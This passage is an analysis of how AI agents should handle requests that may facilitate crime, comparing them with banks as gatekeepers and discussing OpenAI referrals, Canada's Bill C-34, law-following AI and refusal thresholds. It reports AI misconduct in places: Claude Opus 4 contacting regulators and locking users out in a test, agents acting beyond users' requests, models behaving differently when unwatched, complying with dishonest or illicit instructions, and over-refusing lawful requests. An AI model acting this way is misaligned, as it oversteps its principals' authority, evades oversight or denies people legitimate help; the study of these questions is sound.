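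Another difference comes from the Stored Communications Act, which generally forbids communications providers to disclose to the government what their customers write. Van Dort explains that a provider may do so if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. OpenAI's published policy on user data follows that exception, which may be one reason its rule for referrals refers to imminence. A bank, by contrast, has legal immunity when it reports a mere suspicion. If lawmakers want AI companies to report mere suspicions too, they should give them similar protection, because the exceptions for emergencies and users' consent may not cover every case.

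Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches. A law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the pending online safety bill affects Charter rights.

### How many users OpenAI reports

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no earlier figure for comparison, though it plans to publish reports from early 2027 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). So the number can't show whether the looser rule increased referrals, how many referrals concerned a real danger, or how many accounts reviewers considered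 but did not refer.

The figure of 200 referrals suggests that OpenAI is not yet overwhelming the police. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral per million users. OpenAI makes two or three referrals a day, while American banks file about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day.

OpenAI reports child abuse material far more often than it refers users to the police. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 for each police referral over a similar length of time. Part of the gap must reflect how often each problem occurs. But the law also requires the child abuse reports, and a reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image without guessing what the user will do next.

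OpenAI announced new limits on ChatGPT's answers at the same time. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, the chatbot will share less information that someone could misuse. The company is also working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without such signs. It would then restrict many harmless teenagers because of their age, much as a bank might drop a whole category of customers.

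### Canada's Bill C-34

In late February, two policy researchers at McGill University urged ministers to cover chatbots in a revised online harms law. The government introduced a revised bill on 10 June. Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), or Bill C-34, would create a Digital Safety Commission and have it write guidelines on when an online service should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person.

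The wording sets a slightly lower threshold than the banks', since a company would need to suspect only a risk of violence, not a crime. But the commission would decide which cases that meet this threshold call for a notification, and the bill uses "should" rather than "must" for notifying the police. The bill does not list notification among the duties of chatbot companies. The government could perhaps add it later, because the bill allows regulations on how chatbots must deal with users who express an intention to kill or injure someone.

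Bill C-34 requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses such an intention, and to direct her to a crisis service where she can talk to a person. The company must also publish a safety plan that gives its criteria for contacting the police, if it has any, the number of times it contacted them and the agencies it notified. The public version must leave out the circumstances of each case. *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, a law firm's summary in Legal 500, points out that the bill relies on public disclosure where it could have required a report.

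That approach meets several of Diab's objections, and he told The Canadian Press in September that the bill, together with existing criminal law, would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. Publication would also let outsiders compare companies. One that made five referrals a year would have to explain itself if a similar competitor made 500. But the bill does not require companies to search for harmful content, apart from possible rules on blocking uploads of child sexual abuse material. A company could therefore stop looking for violent users and truthfully report that it made no referrals.

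Some critics think the bill already goes too far. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue give AI companies every incentive to protect themselves. The penalties could well make chatbots more cautious in what they write, but they give companies less reason to send the police weak reports, because the bill does not list failure to notify the RCMP as a breach.

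Sharma also wants changes to the Criminal Code, but the federal justice minister's office replied that current criminal law already applies to technology companies. As of 5 December 2026, the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, which will take up amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Debate there has centred on an age limit for social media and the definition of hate speech. OpenAI will keep deciding for itself which Canadian users to report until the commission exists and has written its guidelines.

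## AI agents asked to help with a crime: rules for refusing and evidence of over-refusal

OpenAI's reviewers read Van Rootselaar's messages after ChatGPT had answered them. An AI agent has to decide sooner, because it makes the payment or files the form itself. Suppose a furniture shop in Ohio uses an agent as its bookkeeper, and the agent also books the courier who takes cash to the bank. The owner writes that there is $27,000 in the safe and, without giving a reason, tells the agent to deposit it in three lots, each under $10,000. If he wants to stop the bank from filing a currency report, he is committing the crime of structuring and asking the agent to help.

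No statute specifies what an AI agent must do when asked to help with a crime. Legal scholars have proposed that agents refuse illegal orders, and AI companies publish rules for their own models.

### The law-following proposal

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law, and so should refuse illegal acts even when the principal orders them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the principal. A henchman keeping the shop's books would estimate the chance that the bank notices three deposits, whereas a law-following agent would refuse to help with them because they were illegal, however small that chance was.

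The argument draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An employee has to obey only lawful instructions, and she can't escape liability by pointing to her boss's order. A human bookkeeper therefore has her own reasons to refuse to help the shop owner commit a crime. Software can't be sent to prison, so that threat won't lead it to refuse, or to testify against him in exchange for a lighter sentence. If he replaces her with an AI agent that follows every order, he removes a check on his conduct that the law assumed would be there.

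O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to give priority to the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, rather than obey every law perfectly. They think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest for those that exercise government power. They are unsure when the law should require it of other agents, such as one working for a furniture shop.

The proposal also needs new legislation, because the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling today's AI systems to follow the law to telling cows to follow it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers could get around this by designing an agent to follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules legally apply to it. The developer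 would still have to choose which country's law the agent follows. For example, structuring is a crime in Ohio, but a London shop that split its takings would have no routine currency report to avoid.

### Helping with someone else's crime

In the two long scenarios in *Law-Following AI*, the agents commit the crime themselves. One agent extorts cryptocurrency from a teenager, and a team of agents kills a presidential candidate by hacking his campaign bus. The shop's agent faces a less obvious problem, because taking cash to a bank is lawful unless somebody has a criminal purpose.

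The law on accomplices gives an agent little reason to refuse. According to Just Security, an online law journal, aiding and abetting in American law typically requires that the helper wanted the crime to succeed, so knowing about it is not enough. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that English law similarly requires an intention to assist or encourage the crime.

Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* applies the 1967 California case *People v. Lauria* to AI. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew some of his customers were prostitutes. He charged them no more than anyone else and did nothing special for them, so the court held that his knowing assistance was not criminal. The article argues that a computer program is in a similar position because it has no stake in whether its user succeeds.

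An agent that strictly followed accomplice law could therefore help almost anyone. Even after reading an email in which the owner said he was avoiding the report, it could book the three deposits and still lack the purpose the law requires.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to handle legal requirements about mental states. A court could treat an agent as knowing any information someone had entered into it, or examine the reasoning it wrote before acting. Lawmakers could also drop the mental element. An agent would then break a rule if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. Their example is a false business statement, but the same test could apply to facilitation. The agent would have to refuse if a reasonable bookkeeper who had read the same files would expect the deposits to help the owner evade the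 report.

This version is closer to the objective tests for banks than to accomplice law, but it requires stronger evidence. A bank must report when it has reason to suspect a crime, while this agent would refuse only when a reasonable person would expect one. A reasonable bookkeeper who saw only the owner's first message might suspect structuring but would be unlikely to expect it.

The research agenda in *Law-Following AI* asks how an agent should act when it is unsure what the law requires. The agent might rely on its own reading of the law or predict how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues also doubt that an agent should avoid every action it thinks may be unlawful. These questions mostly concern unclear law, but the law on the shop's deposits is clear and the doubt is about the owner's purpose. Predicting a court's ruling helps little until the agent knows more about the owner.

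### Later work and objections

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the report of that meeting, describes research comparing language models' judgements of reasonable conduct with those of human jurors. When judging negligence, both jurors and models gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to what it costs. This modestly supports an objective test, which requires agents that can recognise what a reasonable person would think.

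The report also warns that an agent might learn to refuse people because of a trait that merely correlates with crime. For example, it could refuse a man help it would give a woman because men commit more violent crimes. Banks risk a similar mistake when they treat a taxpayer number as a sign of illegal work. Participants also worried about perfect enforcement, in which agents would automatically apply every rule, including those that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly.

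*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) questions whether developers can reliably build agents that follow the law. An agent might obey the law in tests but break it when people watch less closely. This objection casts doubt on whether an agent would refuse when it should, but doesn't dispute that it should refuse.

Krook is more concerned with people who use agents to spread out responsibility. An agent can hire several people through online job platforms and give each a harmless-looking errand, so that none of them knows about the crime. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, Krook examines twenty combinations of actor and scenario. Only the one in which a user deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards to have it commit a crime produces direct criminal liability under existing law. In ten others, liability depends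 on what the person knew or intended. A user can also split a criminal task among several agents, much as a bank customer splits cash deposits to avoid reporting, so an agent that judges each step separately can easily miss the crime.

People may also ask machines for dishonest results without spelling them out. The shop owner could tell his agent to "keep the bank off our backs" and leave it to work out how. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were when they could have a machine report for them and just tell it how far to favour profit over accuracy. Language models were also much more likely than human helpers to carry out openly dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions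 reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document called *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The version of 21 January 2026 asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Claude should decline if the possible harm is grave enough, even if only one sender in a million would cause it. It should help if the harm is slight or the benefit large, even if most senders have bad intentions.

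Evidence about a particular user can change whether Claude should help. Claude should explain how to reset a bank password, but not to someone who adds that he wants to steal his grandmother's money. Anthropic also sets a stricter standard for harm that Claude does directly than for harm that another person freely chooses to do with its help, though it doesn't excuse such facilitation.

Askell and colleagues think an unhelpful answer has drawbacks and isn't automatically safe, and they count assuming bad intent on thin evidence as a failure. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* quotes Claude's constitution rejecting "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability", a phrase that could also describe a bank's defensive reports. Claude may decline without giving its reasons, but it must make clear that it isn't helping. A passage that thezvi quotes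 in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector".

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid needless waiting on long tasks, for instance by sending a question to a human and working on something else while it waits for the answer. A pause is most worthwhile just before an action Claude couldn't undo. Anthropic also tells Claude, for now, to essentially rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission. It accepts that such a report could be right in principle, but thinks Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling them.

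OpenAI's rules differ but lead to similar results. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) forbids any use of its models to facilitate the most severe harms, such as acts of violence. For ordinary requests, OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions. They should withhold help they would normally give if the user states or strongly implies a plan to do harm. In ambiguous cases, they may help but express some concern. Agents should check with the user before going beyond the agreed scope of work.

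OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026) explains that its models follow a chain of command and do not try to benefit humanity on their own initiative.

Neither company says how likely a crime must be before its model refuses. Both sets of rules favour helping with the shop owner's first message or asking him a question. If he said he was avoiding the bank's report, both would favour declining. Neither would have the agent contact FinCEN.

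### How often models help and refuse

*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) tested how often models help with crimes, using 269 scenarios and 50 kinds of illicit intent based on real legal cases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave illicit help in nearly half the tests. The models also did badly at warning users about the law. They helped more readily with crimes against society at large than with other crimes, and more readily with common offences than with extreme ones.

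Structuring fits both descriptions because it has no individual victim and looks like ordinary business. We can't infer from the GPT-4o figure how often models refuse at the end of 2026. The pattern may have lasted longer than the figure has, though, because developers have good reason to focus refusal training on violence and weapons.

Refusal rates for criminal requests mean little without the refusal rate for lawful ones, since a model could refuse every criminal request by refusing everything. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. Depending on the test, it refused 85% to 99% of the requests it should have refused and 15% to 29% of those it should have accepted. Tests of this kind often include harmless requests that look harmful, so most users would have seen far fewer refusals.

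As with bank alerts, mistaken refusals outnumber correct ones when few requests are illicit. If 1% of 10,000 borderline requests were illicit, a model with GPT-4.5's refusal rates would refuse between 85 and 99 illicit requests and between 1,485 and 2,871 lawful ones, or at least 15 lawful requests for each illicit one.

These figures concern answers in a chat. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski and Ibrahim, 2025) tests what agents do with tools. In areas such as data protection and discrimination, it gives an agent a harmless request that the agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, then compares the agent's actions with a list based on EU legislation. It also tests whether the agent complies more often when its instructions include the relevant law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) measures how well agents comply with intellectual property law.

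In *EU-Agent-Bench*, the user is innocent and the agent chooses the unlawful method, so an agent could do well on such tests and still mishandle the furniture shop's request. A test of facilitation would have to vary what the agent knows about the user. For example, two agents could get the same books and the same deposit instruction, but one agent's files would mention a courier's $10,000 limit and the other's would include an email about avoiding "the form". The test should also give credit for a sensible question, since an agent that asks the owner for his reason has neither complied nor refused.

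### Agents that reported on their own initiative

Some agents have gone further than refusing. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked for an invented drug company and found evidence of falsified clinical trials. The model had access to email and instructions that encouraged it to act boldly, and it wrote to the Food and Drug Administration without asking anyone. In similar tests it sometimes locked users out of computer systems or contacted the press. Anthropic noted that these results required unusual freedom and instructions, so they don't show how often an ordinary bookkeeping agent would do the same.

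*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested several families of models on a wider range of staged misconduct. The rate of outside reporting varied widely between families. It rose when the instructions urged the agent to act morally, and fell when the agent had a more complex task or clear alternatives. An agent may therefore be less likely to write to a regulator if its firm gives it a named person to tell about a problem.

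The staged evidence in such tests also shows how an agent could be misled. An agent that finds a damning spreadsheet usually can't tell whether it is genuine, a draft, a training exercise or something a rival planted. A bank analyst, by contrast, can consult colleagues and years of account history before filing a report.

### What the bookkeeping agent should do

The agent can book the deposits if its files already explain them. Suppose the courier's contract caps each trip at $10,000 and the owner wants all three trips made on one day. Same-day deposits count together, so splitting them wouldn't conceal anything. Likewise, an analyst can close an alert after finding a reasonable explanation for an odd payment.

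If the files contain no explanation, or the owner wants the deposits made on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the agent should ask him why. This resembles a bank's duty to inquire. The agent should ask an open question, because "Is this about the courier's limit?" would give a guilty owner an excuse. It can also mention the rule against structuring, because an owner who didn't know about it may then deposit all the money at once.

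Suppose he replies that the bank "makes a fuss about big deposits". He could mean the report, or that the tellers dislike counting cash. The agent could hold the deposit and ask a co-owner or the shop's outside accountant, while still paying the suppliers. A British bank does something similar when it seeks consent. Waiting does little harm here because the cash can stay in the safe for another day, but a delay would be much harder to justify for wages due that afternoon. The agent also needs someone else to ask. If the owner runs the shop alone, it can only ask him again.

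If he answers "keep it under ten so they don't file the form", he has said he wants to avoid the report, and the agent should decline to split the deposit. The closest banking rule forbids moving money that a banker knows to be criminal, although the shop's takings may be legal. An American bank with the same information could accept the cash and report him afterwards, but the agent would be carrying out the evasion for him. It can offer to deposit the full $27,000 at once and continue with the rest of the books, much as a British bank can now hold back a suspect sum and leave the customer the rest of his account.

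Ending the whole task resembles closing a bank account. One bad instruction wouldn't justify it, since the shop's employees and suppliers still need to be paid. Dropping every shop that handles a lot of cash would be de-risking. The agent would have good reason to stop if the owner told it to invent furniture sales to explain cash from somewhere else, because the false entries would affect all its work. It should tell him that it is stopping and leave the existing records intact.

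Reporting the owner to the authorities resembles a suspicious activity report, but the agent should need far stronger evidence than a bank does. A furniture shop's software has no duty to file such reports and no compliance department to review them, and the legal immunity that protects banks wasn't written for it. An outside report would be justified only if the law or the principal had authorised one, the evidence left no serious doubt and the harm was grave. Splitting a furniture shop's takings falls far short of that standard. Telling someone inside the business is a much smaller step. If a hired manager had given the instruction, and the owner had asked to hear about irregular handling of cash, an unexplained split would be enough reason for the agent to tell the owner.

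### One threshold or several

Developers could instead have the agent refuse when its suspicion exceeds a single threshold and comply otherwise. Suppose 1,000 shop owners give the same instruction and 100 of them want to avoid the report. With a low threshold, the agent refuses all of them, including the 900 who aren't trying to avoid the report. With a high threshold, it helps all of them, including the 100 who are.

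A graded agent asks every owner for a reason. Suppose 800 of the honest owners and 40 evaders who lie well give explanations that fit their records. The agent pauses the other 160 deposits and consults a second person, who clears 90 from honest owners and 20 from evaders. The agent declines the remaining 50.

| Policy | Evaders helped | Honest owners refused | Questions | Pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
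| Refuse on slight suspicion | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse only when nearly certain | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then pause, then decline | 60 | 10 | 1,000 | 160 |

The graded agent still helps most of the evaders, so it isn't always the best choice. Suppose refusing an honest owner does 1 unit of harm, a pause does 0.2, a question does 0.02, and helping one evader does *h*. Refusing everyone then does 900 units of harm, helping everyone does 100*h*, and the graded policy does 62 + 60*h*. The graded policy does the least harm when helping an evader is between about 1.6 and 14 times as harmful as refusing an honest owner. Below that range the agent might as well help everyone, and above it the agent should refuse everyone.

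This supports Anthropic's approach of setting the threshold according to the severity of the harm. Instructions for making a nerve agent are far above the range, where asking a question would only give a murderer a chance to lie. Much ordinary business probably falls within or below it.

A single threshold is easier for developers to test and for users to predict. If the agent asks too many questions, a busy owner will start approving everything without reading, as bank analysts do when they get too many false alerts. A dishonest owner can also try several explanations until one works. The agent can make this harder by keeping his earlier answers and considering them together, which would also help it notice a task he had split into innocent-looking steps.

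The strongest reason for separate thresholds is that a mistaken report does far more harm than a mistaken question. Suppose agents keep the books of ten million honest firms, and each year one firm in a thousand has records that look criminal to its agent. If the agents ask about the records, 10,000 owners spend a few minutes explaining them. Reporting the firms instead would put all 10,000 under suspicion, and some might lose their bank accounts without ever learning why.

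## Where the comparison between a bank and an AI agent fails

When the furniture shop's owner splits his cash to avoid a currency report, he is the one committing a crime, but his bookkeeping agent and his bank could both obstruct him by refusing to help. Legal scholars call a third party in that position a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make such parties liable for misconduct that they didn't start but might be able to prevent. He thought this was likely to work only under four conditions:

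1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties the state can realistically impose on wrongdoers don't deter it.
2. The third party has too little reason of its own to stop it.
3. The third party can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else he could go.
4. Legal rules can get the third party to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers, who withhold their help, from whistleblowers, who disclose what they know. An American bank that reports a suspicious payment and then makes it acts as a whistleblower, while an agent that declines a task acts as a gatekeeper. The suspicious activity report is therefore a poor model for an agent's refusal.

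### Applying the conditions

Money laundering is serious and hard to deter, since drug dealers already risk long prison sentences and many fraudsters live abroad. Some crimes that people ask AI agents to help with are just as hard to deter, such as a scam run from another country under a false name. But people also ask for help with many small offences, such as letting a flat without the right licence, where the state can simply fine the landlord. In this respect, an agent is like a bank only when the crime is serious and hard to deter.

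Banks lack enough reason of their own to stop launderers, since TD Bank saved money by leaving payments unmonitored. AI developers have better reasons to prevent crime. They wrote rules for refusing before any statute required them, and a spectacular crime can lead to a lawsuit against them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's models and agents. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A shop that splits its deposits will not attract that kind of attention, so a legal duty would add most for crimes that do harm but seldom make the news.

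Agents compare worst with banks on how reliably a refusal prevents the crime. A launderer with millions in cash has few good substitutes for a bank, although Da Ying Sze found a bank with weak controls. If an agent refuses to help the shop owner, he can drive the cash to the bank himself or use a published model that anyone can modify. A refusal prevents much more when the user couldn't do the job alone, as when an amateur wants to break into a hospital's computer network.

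Legal rules get banks to detect laundering, but at great expense. An AI agent already reads a business's emails and ledgers to do its work, so looking for signs of crime takes little extra work. The main harms are mistaken refusals and lost privacy. But the rules would have to apply to the developer or the business using the agent, because software can't pay a fine.

### How much a refusal prevents

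The chance that a refusal will prevent the crime affects how sure an agent should be before it refuses. Let *p* be the chance that a request is criminal, *h* the harm the crime would do, *r* the share of criminals who give up when the agent refuses, and *c* the harm of refusing an honest person. Refusing does more good than harm when *p* × *r* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means when *p* > *c* / (*c* + *r* × *h*).

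In these invented examples, refusing an honest person always does one unit of harm:

| Request | Harm if criminal | Share of criminals who give up | Refuse if the chance of crime exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the shop's cash to the bank in three lots | 5 | 10% | 67% |
| Write 500 personal letters offering pensioners an investment | 100 | 30% | 3% |
| Break into a hospital's network, supposedly to test its security | 10,000 | 80% | 1 in 8,000 |

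If refusing had stopped every shop owner who wanted to evade the report, the first threshold would have been 17% instead of 67%. Developers therefore have a good reason to let agents do questionable tasks that anyone could do, and to be strict when the task depends on the agent's skill.

The formula also gives a lower threshold for refusing a task than for closing a bank account. An honest marketing firm can write its own letters if an agent refuses, but it can't easily pay its staff without a bank. If the refusal did 20 units of harm, as losing an account might, the threshold for the letters would rise from 3% to 40%. The gap between the two thresholds will shrink as people come to depend on agents. An agent that refuses to run a payroll an hour before wages are due may do as much damage as a frozen account.

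### Differences that argue for a higher threshold

The baker's bank had verified her identity and watched her account for eight months before the $80,000 arrived. An agent may see only a single task from somebody it cannot identify. It can't tell whether three deposits are unusual for a shop whose earlier deposits it has never seen. The missing history weakens the evidence without changing the level of risk that justifies a refusal. But a developer who writes rules based on how requests look should require a request to look more incriminating before the agent refuses it when the agent has little other evidence.

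On the other hand, people tell agents things they wouldn't tell a bank. A shop owner won't explain to a teller why he splits his cash deposits, but he may explain it to the software that keeps his books, which can also read his email. An agent that has worked for a shop for a year may have more information about it than the bank does. Lack of history is a reason for an agent to be cautious about refusing strangers, but it is a much weaker reason for an agent that has long kept a customer's books.

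Bank analysts also have better guidance than AI agents on what should raise suspicion. They can consult published red flags and colleagues who have handled similar cases, while there is no equally developed guidance on when a gardener's order for pesticide is suspicious. Agents handle requests on a wider range of subjects, including tenancies, medicines, export permits and copyright, but this difference is smaller than it looks. Laundering laws cover the proceeds of many crimes, so an analyst has to recognise signs of bribery, tax fraud and human trafficking, and a language model has been trained on more legal text than any analyst has read.

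An agent that covers many subjects also raises more false alarms. Suppose it checks every request against 50 areas of law, and each check independently flags one lawful request in a thousand. Together the checks would flag nearly 5% of lawful requests. To bring the total back to one in a thousand, the agent would have to reduce each check's false alarms to about one in 50,000 lawful requests, which in practice means requiring stronger evidence in every area.

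### Differences that argue for a lower threshold

A bank that lets a doubtful payment through can still send a report to an FIU, which may connect it with reports from other banks. An agent has nowhere to send such a report, so if it writes the 500 letters despite its doubts, no investigator will learn what it noticed. Refusing is one of the few ways an agent can act on a suspicion, so it should sometimes refuse on evidence that a bank would only report.

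This argument is weak when the task passes through a business that has to report. The shop's bank will see the three deposits whatever the agent does, and can report them. The argument is stronger for the letters, since the printer and the post office have no duty to look for fraud. Governments could create a body to receive agents' reports, but it would need staff who could handle every kind of crime, and it would probably receive a great many false alarms.

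The threshold for asking a question should be much lower for an agent than for a bank. An analyst with questions about the baker's money has to contact her, wait for documents and avoid revealing any suspicious activity report. An agent can ask within seconds, often while its user is still at the keyboard.

An agent can easily ask a user for an explanation, but the answer may be unreliable. A user who gives a bad explanation can often start a new session and try a better one, while a bank's customer can't erase the first from the bank's records. Asking also causes a longer delay when an agent works overnight, because the job stops until somebody wakes up. It is most useful when the agent can check the answer against something the user didn't write to justify the request, such as last year's accounts.

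### Differences that call for another response

A bank must hide its suspicion report from the customer, but an AI agent should decline suspicious requests openly. An agent that secretly reported its owner while still keeping his books would be deceiving the person it works for. Owners would soon learn to tell their agents as little as possible, and the agents would lose the information they need to distinguish honest requests from criminal ones.

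An open refusal warns a guilty user, which is a serious problem if he is planning a murder, because he may hide his plans better next time. For most offences this matters less, because no investigation is under way that the warning could disrupt.

The conflict mostly disappears when the bank is the agent's principal. A bank's own customer service agent has to keep suspicion reports confidential, just as its human staff do. It can decline to discuss the subject without telling the customer anything false.

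Banks respond to fines partly because their employees fear for their jobs. A model has no job to lose, and its caution comes mainly from its training and instructions. In principle, a developer could train it to accurately weigh the harm of a wrongful refusal against the harm of a missed crime, which a nervous compliance officer may be unable to do. But developers share two familiar weaknesses of gatekeepers that Tuch (2017) lists in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*: they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, and they depend on money from the clients they are supposed to watch. A developer will train its model to refuse too much if it fears lawsuits, or too little if it fears losing subscribers.

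Liability based on what a developer knew could make this worse. Krook points out that internal tests and audits might become evidence that a developer knew its model could commit certain crimes, so a developer could reduce that risk by testing less. The equivalent of a bank's duty to monitor payments would be a duty to test how often a model helps criminals and how often it refuses lawful requests.

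Copies of one model also share its mistakes. Suppose each of three banks wrongly refuses 2% of honest firms, and their mistakes are unrelated. Of a million honest firms, the first bank would refuse 20,000, but only about eight would be refused by all three. If the banks used the same model and it made the same mistakes at each, all three would refuse the same 20,000 firms. A shared error does more harm to each person it affects, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for refusing. People also need a way to complain to the developer, because switching to another business that uses the same model won't help.

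Real banks are less independent than this example assumes. They buy similar screening software and read the same warnings, and by 2013 almost no bank would serve Somali transfer firms. A mistake shared by agents running on one model is also easier to correct, since a developer can retrain that model faster than regulators can change how a thousand banks behave. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and a refused user rarely knows how many others were refused too.

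### Agents with the customer's password

Some bank customers have given AI agents their login details, and major American banks have been shutting those agents out, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Axios reported that some agents tried to do things their users apparently hadn't asked for, but there is little public evidence that such behavior is common. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents without having seen any rogue ones, and Charles Schwab's chief executive said his firm had few to block.

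*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup lets customers share read-only information with certain services but forbids outside agents to log in or make transactions. Bank of America says it will keep its limits while it works out who is liable for payments an agent authorises. A customer who shares a password may bear the loss, because the bank can't treat the resulting payments as unauthorised.

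Blocking agents protects customers from rogue ones, but the banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. American current accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could automatically move idle cash to an account paying 3.3% or more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings, according to an analysis by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm.

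Refusing all outside agents resembles de-risking, although the bank's customers keep their accounts and can still make payments themselves. Many banks can't yet assess agents individually. According to Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company, 52% of banks could not tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40% of organisations across industries (American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*). A temporary block is therefore reasonable, but it would be harder to justify if an agent could prove who owned it and what its owner had allowed it to do.

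Gorelov (2025), in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, proposes checks of this kind, in which a bank would verify the agent's origin and owner, record the limits the customer had set, and keep monitoring what the agent did. Gorelov thinks anti-money-laundering rules might already require banks to link each agent to a verified customer. Ordinary monitoring may also need to change, because software built around human habits might flag the baker's agent as suspicious if it moved everything above $2,000 into savings every day. The account history that gives a bank its advantage over an agent would then partly record the agent's behaviour.

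The brokerage Robinhood limits AI agents rather than banning them. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, its accounts for agents keep the money separate, cap what the agent can do and include a switch to turn it off, but leave the risk with the customer. Such limits reduce the harm a bad agent can do even when the firm can't tell in advance which agents are bad.

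The OCC's November framework for examiners supports judging agents by what they can do. In it, the OCC suggests rating AI by its authority and the consequences of failure. The OCC notes that a simple program able to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents (OCC, 2026). The framework mostly concerns banks' own AI, which the OCC calls "super intelligence". It also touches on outside agents that use bank channels, but it creates no enforceable standards (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Financial services lawyers say the growing use of AI agents in transactions could test consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits (Law360, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*).

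If banks let AI agents make payments, the agent and the bank will both act as gatekeepers for the same payment. If each independently caught 60% of criminal payments, together they would catch 84%. But if each relied on the other and caught only 30%, together they would catch 51%, less than the 60% that one careful gatekeeper would catch alone. Tuch counts such interactions among the known problems of gatekeeper liability. Errors affecting honest customers would also add up, since nearly 4% of lawful payments would fail if each gatekeeper wrongly stopped 2%. An agent can reasonably leave some doubtful payments to the bank, provided the bank has the information it needs to judge them.

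### Whose knowledge counts

The bank often won't have information that the agent has. Suppose a shop's agent reads an email showing that a supplier's invoice is false, and then tells the bank to pay it. The owner never opened the email, and the bank sees an ordinary payment. Only the agent processed the warning, and it is software with no legal duties.

If a human bookkeeper had read the email, the law would generally treat the shop as knowing what she learned in her job. Courts haven't settled whether an AI agent's records also count as the shop's knowledge or are more like unopened mail. Either way, convicting the owner of a crime that requires knowledge would normally depend on his own state of mind. If he told the agent never to show him evidence of fraud, he deliberately avoided learning about it, which meets half of the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness. Prosecutors would still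 have to show that he thought fraud was highly probable. If he simply didn't read the agent's summaries, he was careless, which isn't enough for willful blindness.

The user might also have asked for one crime and the agent committed another. Krook explains that a user who intends a crime will generally be responsible if the agent commits a larger one of the same kind, provided he foresaw that it might. He would not be responsible for an unrelated crime that he neither intended nor foresaw, even though his instruction led to it.

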